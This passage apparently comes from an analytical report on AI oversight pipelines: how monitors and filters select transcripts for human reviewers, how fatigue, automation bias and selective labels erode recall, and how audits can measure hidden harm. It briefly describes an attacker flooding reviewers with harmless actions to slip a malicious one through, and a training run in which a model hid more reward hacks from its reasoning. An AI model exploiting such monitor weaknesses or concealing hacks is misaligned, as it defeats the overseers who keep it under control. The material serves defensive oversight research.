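Field evidence also casts doubt on the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities, each warning that two aircraft might get too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not get too close more often.

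A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect, but controllers might also be less affected because they watch the aircraft themselves, and they often acted before the alert sounded. An overseer who reads only flagged transcripts usually has no independent view of the agents and depends much more on the monitor. The overseer also sees a higher share of false alarms. About half of the alarms were true in both the gauge experiment and the air traffic study, compared with 7.4% of the monitor's flags in the example.

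### Reviewer attention as a budget

If each review uses up some of a reviewer's attention, reviewing more cases could let more dangerous actions through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a guard that scores the risk of an agent's actions. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it or because a tired reviewer approved it.

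The model's reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. He had labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need human approval or to be blocked.

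| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews is then tired enough to approve the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the guard sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes.

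No human reviewers took part, and Turan states that the benefit of sending fewer cases follows from the model's assumptions about how people tire. Another assumption is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so a lighter workload would have helped them much less than it helps the reviewer in the model.

The order of the cases matters too. In the model, sending more cases does harm because routine actions use up attention before a dangerous one arrives. A user approving an agent's actions as they come up can't avoid this, but someone reviewing actions after the fact can read the most suspicious transcripts first. Adding less suspicious ones at the end would then do no harm in the model, because the reviewer would have already read the others and would still catch at least a fifth of the dangerous ones added.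 The model leaves out the possibility that real reviewers might rush if they knew 1,000 cases were waiting, or might still be tired the next day.

### Better vigilance, but more reliance

A second-stage filter could make overseers better at judging the cases they see. It raises the share of those cases that are harmful, so overseers should miss fewer of the harmful ones. They should also act on flags more readily, because fewer are false alarms.

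But the gauge experiment suggests that when there are fewer false alarms, people also relax more while the alarm is silent. The same filter also lowers end-to-end recall, so more harmful transcripts fail to reach the queue, while overseers may become less inclined to look beyond it.

Misses can correct this excessive reliance, but only if people find out about them. In the gauge experiment, students whose alarm often missed failures wrongly relied on its silence in only 5% of the cases it missed. They knew in advance that it would miss some, they could see the gauge, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. An overseer who sees only the queue gets no such signal when a harmful transcript is missing from it.

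Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar trade-off in a single task. People searched mammograms using software that marked suspicious areas. When they had a range of targets to look for, the prevalence effect disappeared. But people were more likely to misjudge a mass outside the marked area.

Overseers may also lose the skills they need to notice what a filter misses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Much of their evidence comes from people using AI for other work, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show how quickly transcript reviewers would lose their skills. But a reviewer who reads only transcripts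 that two AI models have already judged suspicious gets little practice at spotting harm without the models' help.

Overseers who stay alert and trust the flags are therefore still poorly protected against a filter that discards too much. With the harsher second stage described earlier, they would have just as much reason to stay alert and take each flag seriously, even though almost none of the harmful transcripts would reach them.

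## When does withholding information help the overseer?

Withholding information can help an overseer judge individual cases when that information would have misled them or distracted them from something more useful. This can happen even if the filter's designer and the overseer want the same decisions. But the selection of information that works best for judging cases is usually a poor one for judging the monitor.

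### When attention has a cost

Blackwell's ordering assumes that reading takes no effort. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) starts instead from the economist Herbert Simon's observation that, when information is plentiful, most of the burden falls on the person who has to take it in. In models of rational inattention, a reader chooses how much to read, and which parts, by weighing the effort against the chance of a better decision. The reader will skip accurate, relevant material if it takes too much effort to absorb.

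Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, asked whether a well-meaning designer should ever hide information from a reader who finds it effortful to take in. The designer wants the reader to make good decisions but gives no weight to the reader's effort, and the reader can ignore anything the designer provides. They proved that providing all the information is best in every decision problem if and only if there is only one issue to learn about. When there are several, hiding information about one can lead the reader to give more attention to another.

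Suppose an overseer with a queue of cases can read two documents, one with statistics about the filter and one with background notes on each case. The overseer thinks an hour of reading is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one wrong verdict. The invented figures below assume that the documents would prevent some of the same errors.

| What the overseer reads | Hours | Wrong verdicts prevented | Verdicts minus hours |
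|---|---|---|---|
| Neither document | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The statistics | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The notes | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 7 | 2 |

An overseer with access to both the statistics and the notes reads only the statistics, which help the most for the effort required, and avoids four wrong verdicts. If the designer removes the statistics, the overseer reads the notes and avoids six.

Withholding a document works because the designer and the overseer weigh the overseer's effort differently. The overseer spends three more hours reading and is worse off by their own reckoning. A designer who cared about the overseer's time as much as the overseer does would provide both documents and let the overseer choose. A manager who could require the overseer to read both would do even better, because that prevents seven wrong verdicts.

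Withholding information never helps a designer who wants only good decisions when the overseer faces a single yes-or-no question. On the earlier dashboard, where a monitor was either adequate or inadequate, such a designer would always show the truth. Bloedel and Segal also point out that full disclosure is best for a reader who has a fixed amount of attention and can use all of it without effort. That reader will focus on whatever is most useful, so extra information does no harm. A reviewer with 13 paid hours a week may be close to this, provided they can find the most useful material without reading everything first.

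### A report that is vague on purpose

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) uses a simpler version of the model to work out what the designer should hide. Its example is a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. The same mathematics fits an overseer who needs to know whether a monitor's threshold is too low, about right or too high, coded as −1, 0 and 1. The overseer has to learn both whether the threshold is wrong and in which direction.

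The overseer gives an estimate from −1 to 1, and the error is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. Reading changes the probabilities the overseer gives to the three possibilities, and the effort is the sum of the squared changes, multiplied by a cost of attention, *κ*. The errors below follow from the model if all three possibilities are equally likely.

| Cost of attention, *κ* | Best report | Average error with the best report | Average error with full disclosure |
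|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveals everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Describes some wrong thresholds as about right | 0 to 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Describes every correct threshold as wrong in the same direction | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Describes some correct thresholds as too low and the rest as too high | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Above 2 | Reveals nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a cost of about 0.68, an overseer with a full report learns only whether to guess high or low, so they estimate 2/3 or −2/3 every time, even when the threshold is about right. The best report describes one in eight wrong thresholds as about right. The overseer reads all of this report because it is easier to absorb in full and less useful to skim, and the average error falls from 0.22 to 0.08.

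A designer could easily do harm with this method. If the overseer would have read the full report anyway, the vaguer one raises the average error from 0 to 0.08. The designer therefore has to know how burdensome the overseer finds reading closely. The overseer also has to know the rule and allow for it, which many participants in the experiments on selection neglect failed to do.

Bloedel and Segal's model, in which the reader must make an effort to understand the designer's message, suggests a more practical design. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that a well-meaning designer should give a plain recommendation when the right action is clear and full information when it isn't. The reader then pays closer attention to the doubtful cases. In a monitoring queue, blatant cases might come with only a verdict and doubtful ones with the full transcript. This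 depends on the designer correctly identifying which cases are clear.

A designer whose aims differ from the reader's can benefit from supplying a lot of detail, because an inattentive reader will make mistakes with it. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, adds that a sender with a stake in the outcome may reveal more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, since the reader must first have a reason to look. A long, detailed report from a team that wants approval is therefore not necessarily candid.

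### Showing advice only where it helps

Designers can also measure whether a piece of information improves people's decisions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, studied when to show people an AI system's prediction before they decide a case. They define the prediction's value in each case as the expected reduction in error:

value of information = expected error without the prediction − expected error with it

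The prediction's value is 0.1 if people misjudge 30% of similar cases without it and 20% with it. The value is negative if the prediction would lead people to make more mistakes.

Suppose the designer can show the prediction in only a certain share of cases. The best rule is to show it where it helps most, and never where it does harm. If the prediction helps in half of all cases and the limit is 30%, the designer shows it in the 30% where it helps most. If the limit is 80%, the designer still shows it in only 50%, because it would do harm in the rest.

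A person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without the prediction. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore used judgements that different people had made about the same cases, some with help and some without, and trained a model to estimate both error rates. One dataset had 1,000 emails to classify as legitimate or fraudulent. The other had 1,200 blurry or noisy images to sort into 16 categories, with a shortlist of likely categories as the help.

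| Task | Accuracy with no predictions | Accuracy with all predictions | Highest accuracy with selected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81%, at a 30% budget |
| Images | 77% | 85% | 86%, at a 90% budget |

Showing people predictions made them worse at judging emails on average, but showing only the right ones made them slightly better. A simpler rule, which showed predictions for the cases where a classifier was least certain, never beat showing no predictions on the emails, because predictions don't necessarily help in hard cases.

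The gains are small, and each figure in the last column is the best result from nine budgets, so the gains may be partly luck. Errors in the estimated values can also lower accuracy. At larger budgets, the selective rule showed some email predictions that hurt accuracy, which fell slightly below what people achieved with no predictions.

The researchers then ran two user studies with 545 people, each of whom classified 20 emails or images. Some participants chose when to request help, with a limit of 6 or 14 items. For others, the learned policy decided when to show help.

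| | Participants requested help | The policy provided help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on emails | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy on images | 77% | 80% |
| Email advice followed | 96% | 85% |
| Image advice followed | 93% | 91% |

The policy did better than the participants' own choices on images but no clearly better or worse on emails, possibly because people followed the email advice less often when they hadn't asked for it. If they had always followed the advice the policy showed them, their accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82%.

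The gap in following advice has another plausible explanation. People probably asked for help when they were unsure, and unsure people are more likely to accept an answer. Giacchetta and colleagues acknowledge that their studies weren't designed to establish the cause. The cause matters for monitoring because reviewers usually receive flags and AI-written summaries without asking for them. A filter that picks the most useful advice may achieve less than its designer expects if reviewers don't follow that advice.

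### What reviewers infer from a blank

The benchmark results for emails and images assume that a person who sees no prediction decides as if no AI system were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, including when it is wrong. Selective prediction is meant to reduce this bias by hiding predictions that are likely to mislead people, often those the AI is uncertain about.

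The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw a score for every condition. The other 134 saw only some scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

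The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones, about 11% of those hidden, because a real system would make some mistakes. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw no prediction, and the equivalent decisions in the other settings.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Selected predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
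| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and hiding those predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy. The improvement came from a drop in unneeded treatments, almost to the level without AI. Missed treatments stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more common than without AI.

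The unassisted cases always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference from the baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, which the researchers assigned at random. Hiding the wrong predictions didn't reduce misses in that comparison either.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a blank to mean that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily, so clinicians gave less thought to the others. The clinicians also rated these cases as harder than similar cases without AI.

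Experience with decision-support tools may help. Compared with no AI, the miss rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

A monitor could have a similar effect by commenting on only some steps in a transcript. Suppose its output explains why an agent's file deletions look suspicious but omits the agent's network traffic because its confidence was low. A reviewer might treat the network traffic as cleared. This is only a plausible guess, since treating patients is very different from reading transcripts, but a clear explanation of what the blank meant didn't prevent the problem among clinicians.

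### Choosing which facts to highlight

A filter can also select facts within a case. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* analyses algorithms that pick a few facts from a long record for a person to read. Which facts it is best to pick depends on whether the reader is sophisticated (takes into account why the algorithm chose them) or naive (takes them at face value).

To adapt one of the paper's examples to a transcript, suppose an agent ran either zero or one risky commands and deleted either zero or nine files, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of these two numbers. It shows the number of commands if their sum is odd and the number of files if it is even.

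| Risky commands | Files deleted | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No files deleted |
| 1 | 0 | One risky command |
| 0 | 9 | No risky commands |
| 1 | 9 | Nine files deleted |

A sophisticated reader can work out both numbers every time. If they see one risky command, they know the total is odd, so the agent deleted no files. A naive reader who sees the same thing doesn't know how many files the agent deleted and guesses the average, 4.5. Across the four cases, the naive reader's average squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the number of deleted files, the error would be 0.25 for both readers.

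Designing for naive readers also has a drawback, because it can waste information that a sophisticated reader would have inferred from the selection. But it is safer, because in the paper's model a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one on average, so a rule that works for naive readers works for both. The best rule for naive readers is also easier to compute. A computer can try every possible selection, as long as the number of facts to show is small, whereas finding the best rule for sophisticated readers can be intractable even when the algorithm shows only one fact. Enke's participants included many people of both types, which is another reason not to rely on readers to decode the selection.

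When readers are naive and the yes-or-no facts are unrelated, the best facts to show are those that would surprise the reader most. If 95% of agents leave their activity logs on, telling the reader that this agent left its log on corrects a squared error of only 0.0025, while telling them that it switched the log off corrects one of about 0.9.

Showing fewer facts is sometimes better even when there is room for more. In one simulation, simulated readers estimated the characteristics of about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. An algorithm that chose up to ten facts for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm could leave out typical facts that might mislead readers about an unusual home.

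To choose the facts that will most help a reader, an algorithm has to score each selection by how close it would bring the reader to the right answer, so it needs that answer or a good estimate of it. A monitor usually has only an estimate. If the monitor misclassified a harmful transcript as harmless, the algorithm would select facts that made the transcript look harmless. The reader could then reach the wrong verdict even after checking that every fact was true.

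### A good queue is a poor sample

All these methods choose what to show by how much it helps with the decision at hand, so what the overseer sees is unrepresentative. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the filter hid every wrong prediction, so clinicians saw only correct ones in that group. Anyone who judged the AI by those predictions would have thought it never made a mistake.

The pipeline from the earlier sections shows how sharp the conflict can be. The table sorts its 100,000 transcripts by how far they got.

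| Where the transcript ended up | Transcripts | Harmful | Chance that a random one is harmful | What reading these transcripts can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 80 | 60 | 75% | Harm the overseer can act on |
| Discarded by the second stage | 999 | 20 | 2% | How much harm the second stage throws away |
| Never flagged | 98,921 | 20 | 0.02% | How much harm the monitor misses |

If the overseer has time for 80 cases and wants to find as much harm as possible, all 80 should come from the queue. Replacing a random one of them with a random discarded flag reduces the number of harmful transcripts found by 0.73 on average. Replacing it with an unflagged transcript reduces the number slightly more, so neither is worth showing under the value-of-information rule.

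The flagged transcripts that the second stage discards contain the evidence about the pipeline that the overseer is missing. The overseer can correct for the second stage's selection only if they know its error rates. Somebody has to read discarded transcripts to find those rates and to notice if they change.

Improving the filter can make the conflict worse. Suppose the second stage passed the same 60 true flags but only 2 false alarms instead of 20. The overseer would find just as much harm and save three hours of reading. But 97% of the queue would be harmful, while still only 7.4% of the monitor's flags would be correct. An overseer who judged the monitor by the queue would overrate it even more than before.

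The same conflict can affect what else the overseer gets to read. In the two-document example, the designer improved the overseer's verdicts by removing the statistics about the filter, which were also the overseer's best information about whether to trust the monitor.

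## What happens when overseers' verdicts are used to adjust the monitor?

A company can use overseers' verdicts on whether each flag was right as labels for retraining the monitor or adjusting its threshold. The adjusted monitor then produces the next queue, which overseers also label. Because they label only what they see, the queue can look better after every round even as the monitor catches less.

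### A threshold that keeps rising

Suppose agents again produce 100,000 transcripts a week, of which 100 are harmful. This time there is no second-stage filter, so overseers read every flag, and they judge each one correctly. In the first round, 93% of the flags are false alarms, so the team raises the threshold. The team raises it again after the second round.

| Round | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False alarms | Precision of the queue | Harmful transcripts missed |
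|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% | 20 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 60 |

Someone who judged the monitor by its queue would trust it far more in round 3 than in round 1, even though its recall has halved. The number of confirmed harmful cases has also halved, so the agents seem better behaved.

Raising the threshold can be worthwhile. At ten minutes a case, the first rise saves 153 hours of reading and loses 20 harmful transcripts, or nearly eight hours saved for each transcript lost. The second rise loses another 20 but saves only 18 hours, less than an hour for each. A company might reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second, but a team that looked only at precision would accept both.

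The team could have worked out these losses beforehand, because overseers had already labelled every transcript that the higher threshold would drop. But the team has no current labels for the transcripts that a lower threshold would add. The round 1 labels are useful for a while but go out of date as the agents change. If a new agent causes a kind of harm that scores just below the round 3 threshold, nobody will label an example of it, and the team will have no reason to lower the threshold again.

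Retraining has a similar problem. If the team trains the monitor only on the 50 transcripts flagged in round 3, the monitor gets no examples of the harm it misses. If the team adds the unflagged transcripts and assumes they are harmless, 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts in the training data will be labeled harmless.

### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. In general, the data include a case's outcome only when a yes-or-no decision about the case went one way. Partial verification bias in medical testing arises in the same way, but when verdicts are used to adjust the monitor, the incomplete data also change the next round of decisions.

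In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records for the loans its officers had approved, so he could easily test an AI system's decisions to refuse those loans. He had no such records for testing the system's decisions to approve loans that officers had refused, because those loans were never made. Similarly, a monitoring team can easily use existing verdicts to test a higher flagging threshold, but not a lower one, which would flag cases that overseers never reviewed.

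Without further assumptions, the missing outcomes leave a range of possible answers. D'Amour explains that the range's width depends on how many cases the existing system rejected but the new one would accept. Suppose the team in round 3 considers going back to the round 2 threshold, which would flag another 110 transcripts a week. If the old labels no longer apply, anywhere from 0 to 110 of those could be harmful as far as the team can tell, although the true number is 20.

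Existing differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method compares an algorithm with the most lenient decision-maker, whose choices reveal the most outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in the paper D'Amour's commentary discusses, get a tighter range by combining outcomes from two groups in a randomised trial, one with AI assistance and one without. A company whose teams used different thresholds could similarly learn from the lowest one. But neither method provides information about cases that every decision-maker rejects. To learn about those, somebody has to accept a few on purpose, which is known as exploration.

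A monitor that learns only from the mistakes overseers see can get stuck at a bad threshold. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) includes a proof that an algorithm that learns only from its errors will never reach the best rule if it starts from a suboptimal fixed cut-off and every decision whose outcome it sees turns out to be right. A monitor with a threshold so high that it raised no false alarms would be stuck in this way. Its queue would have 100% precision, so overseers' labels would reveal no errors to correct, however much harm it missed. The paper's remedy is to make some decisions at random during learning, even when the best final rule involves no chance.

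### What one-sided feedback costs

*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) analyzes how many mistakes exploration causes when a learner accepts or rejects cases one at a time and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. In the usual illustration, the learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, but it never finds out what a discarded apple was like. For a monitor, flagging a transcript is like tasting an apple, and harmful transcripts are the good apples because they are what the monitor is looking for.

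*Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* describes an application even closer to a review queue. A filter forwards some documents to a user, who marks each as interesting or not. The documents the filter holds back stay unlabelled.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, give the main result from the original work. Take an algorithm that normally learns the right answer after every case, and suppose it makes at most *M*₊ false-positive mistakes and *M*₋ false-negative ones. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a randomised algorithm that needs feedback only on accepted cases. Over *T* cases, the converted algorithm makes on average at most

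*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes. You can get the second term by supposing that the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with a small probability *p*. This wastes at most *pT* tastings. The learner corrects a wrong belief about discarded apples only when it happens to taste one, which takes 1/*p* mistakes on average, so *M*₋ corrections cost *M*₋/*p* mistakes. The sum is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where each part equals √(*T* × *M*₋).

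Suppose an algorithm with full feedback would make at most 10 mistakes of each kind over 100,000 cases. With one-sided feedback, the best *p* is 1%, and the limit rises from 20 mistakes to 2,010. About half of those are unnecessary checks and half are misses. This limit is a worst case, since a week with only 100 harmful transcripts could not produce 1,000 misses. The formula also treats a miss and an unnecessary check as equally bad. If a miss were 25 times as bad, the best *p* would be 5%.

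How many extra mistakes one-sided feedback causes depends heavily on whether harmful or harmless transcripts are rare. Suppose exactly one kind of transcript is harmful and nobody knows which. With full feedback, a learner can miss it once and recognise it from then on. With one-sided feedback, Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of transcripts. If exactly one kind were harmless instead, the learner could flag everything until its first false alarm revealed the exception, so it would make at most one mistake. Monitoring is much closer to the first case, because nearly all transcripts are harmless.

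These results assume that some rule available to the learner fits every label. Raman and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule still grows at roughly the square-root rate.

Exploration doesn't have to be random. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) present a deterministic algorithm that learns from one-sided feedback, with a guarantee only slightly worse than that of the best randomised algorithms. Unlike a fixed threshold, such an algorithm has to accept some cases that it would reject if only the current case mattered.

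A team that reviews stored transcripts can also choose the order in which to read them. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) studied a learner that can choose its order, much as a company chooses which job applicants to interview. Choosing the order makes some problems much easier, but their results imply that mistakes still grow at roughly the square-root rate when any single case might be the only one worth finding.

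### How people fill in missing outcomes

People who learn from one-sided feedback tend to become too confident. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained why in 1978. An employer sees how the people they hire perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If most of the new employees do well, the employer trusts their own judgement more. But if 70% of all applicants would have done well, hiring at random would have a 70% success rate, and good training could raise it further.

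A monitor's precision is better evidence than the employer's success rate, because harm is so rare that random flags would almost never be right. But precision is still weak evidence about recall.

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues proposed in 2007 that when people get no feedback on a case, they remember it as having turned out the way they expected. The researchers called this constructivist coding. Their experimental results fitted this idea better than the alternative, that people learn only from the outcomes they see.

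The two ways of learning would lead overseers to different beliefs about the agents. In round 3, an overseer who learned only from visible outcomes might think that most transcripts were harmful, because 80% of the queue is. An overseer who filled in the unseen outcomes would remember all 99,950 unflagged transcripts as harmless and estimate a base rate of 0.04% instead of the true 0.1%. That overseer would be right about 99.94% of the unflagged transcripts but wrong about the 60 harmful ones, which are the misses that lower the monitor's recall. They would also remember those 60 as correct decisions by the monitor, so their confidence in it would grow each week even though they had learned nothing about what it missed.

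### How one visible error moves trust

Trust in automation also changes from case to case, and a visible error usually changes it more than a success does. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust in a reliable pump rose slowly, then fell sharply after each of two faults.

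Yang and colleagues measured these changes with an automated aid that erred more often, giving correct recommendations 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They asked 75 people to pick out which of two pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale.

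The aid's failures again changed participants' trust more than its successes did, but the size of each change also depended on the participant's own answers. A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and perhaps also when the participant had been right before seeing the recommendation. A success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture.

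These participants could see every error the aid made. An overseer who reads only flags sees false alarms but not misses, so the rising threshold removes nearly all the events that would lower trust. The overseer sees more than 12 false alarms for every true flag in round 1, but only one for every four true flags in round 3. Even if each false alarm lowered trust three times as much as a true flag raised it, the 40 true flags in round 3 would outweigh the 10 false alarms, and the 60 misses would have no effect.

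A miss that comes to light could have a very large effect on overseers' trust. People often discover a miss because it has caused damage, and Yang and colleagues found that trust falls further after a bad outcome. Overseers' trust may then depend less on how many harmful transcripts the monitor misses than on whether one of them causes a noticeable incident. The experiment tested mostly young adults on a simple memory task, so the size of the effect may be quite different for trained reviewers.

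Changes in trust can also affect the verdicts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models judges who receive algorithmic risk scores. In one model, a judge follows the algorithm's advice less often as it labels more people high-risk; in another, the judge does so as its visible errors increase. These are assumptions based on earlier research rather than new measurements, but they suggest how false alarms could speed up the loop. If overseers in round 1 were so used to false alarms that they dismissed 24 of the 80 true flags, the monitor's measured precision would be 5% instead of 7%. The team would have even more reason to raise the threshold, and retraining on those labels would train the monitor not to flag 24 transcripts it had correctly flagged.

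### When training changes the agent

In the threshold example, the monitor changes but the agents behave as before. A company that also trains its agents on signs of misbehaviour can change what the agents reveal. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give Google's account of an accident of this kind. Google penalised reward hacking during training, that is, taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. In one run, the penalty also covered the model's written reasoning.

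Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

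In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence for both results is limited because the affected run was small and Google didn't use it for any production model.

Google's result concerned training pressure rather than a dashboard, and no filter hid the reasoning from an overseer. But someone who measured hacking by searching the model's reasoning for it would have seen a large drop, even though hacking probably increased. Exploration would also be less useful here than in the threshold example, because a reviewer who opened a random unflagged transcript could read all of the model's reasoning and find no mention of the shortcut. The reviewer would have to spot it in the model's actions.

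## How can the hidden cases be measured at an affordable cost?

Overseers can estimate how much harm a filter hides by reading a random sample of what it holds back, planting harmful test cases at the start of the pipeline, or comparing the cases it shows them with harm that people discover in other ways. Each method costs far less than reading everything. The best choice depends mainly on how rare harm is among the cases the filter holds back.

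In the running example, 99,920 of the week's 100,000 transcripts never reach the overseer, and 40 of them are harmful.

### Why a simple random audit finds so little

In a random audit, someone reads a random sample of the cases the filter would hide, with a known probability of drawing each case. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of the 99,920 hidden transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 167 hours. One hidden transcript in 2,500 is harmful, so the audit finds 0.4 harmful transcripts on average, and about two audits in three find none.

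An auditor who reads *n* randomly chosen hidden transcripts and finds no harmful ones has only an upper limit on the share that is harmful. If that share is *p*, the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the harmful share is no more than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 1,000 transcripts are all harmless, the upper limit is 0.3%, or about 300 harmful transcripts among the 99,920. An overseer who had confirmed 60 cases in the queue could then conclude only that end-to-end recall was at least 60 out of 360, or 17%. Lowering the limit to 40 would require 7,500 harmless transcripts in a row, which would take 1,250 hours to read. An audit of that size would find three harmful transcripts on average, so it would probably find at least one.

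Small random audits are still good at ruling out common failures. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes researchers spending tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests to check the AI models that had scored them. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that ignored the models' scores, and they didn't see many important misses. If 100 random transcripts contained no misses, then by the rule of three, misses could still occur in up to 3% of all transcripts. That would be good evidence that the scorer wasn't failing constantly, but serious sabotage could be much rarer than 3%.

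### Reading more where harm is likelier

Of the 40 hidden harmful transcripts, 20 are among the 999 discarded flags and 20 are among the 98,921 transcripts the monitor never flagged. To find one harmful transcript, an auditor has to read for about eight hours among the discarded flags, or more than 800 hours among the unflagged transcripts.

It therefore makes sense to sample the two groups at different rates, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Reading 200 discarded flags takes 33 hours and turns up four harmful transcripts on average. Those 200 are a fifth of the discarded flags, so the estimated total is about 20 harmful transcripts. Because four is a small number, the 95% interval around that estimate is wide, from about 8 to 50. The overseer would learn that the second stage passes somewhere between 55% and 88% of true flags, which is imprecise but enough to expose a very bad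 filter. Under the harsher second stage described earlier, which passed only 6 of the 80 true flags, the same audit would turn up about 14 harmful transcripts instead of four.

Anthropic's April report includes two real cases that such an audit could have found. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline didn't surface either, probably because the second stage focused on behaviour that could lead to catastrophe.

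To combine the groups, the auditor counts each harmful transcript as 1 divided by its chance of being read. This is called inverse-probability weighting:

estimated total = sum of 1 / (chance of being read), over every harmful transcript found

When the auditor reads one in five transcripts from a group, each harmful transcript found counts as five, because it represents itself and, on average, four others that nobody read. The table shows a typical week in which the auditor reads 1,000 hidden transcripts.

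| Group | Transcripts | Number read | Harmful ones found | Weight of each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
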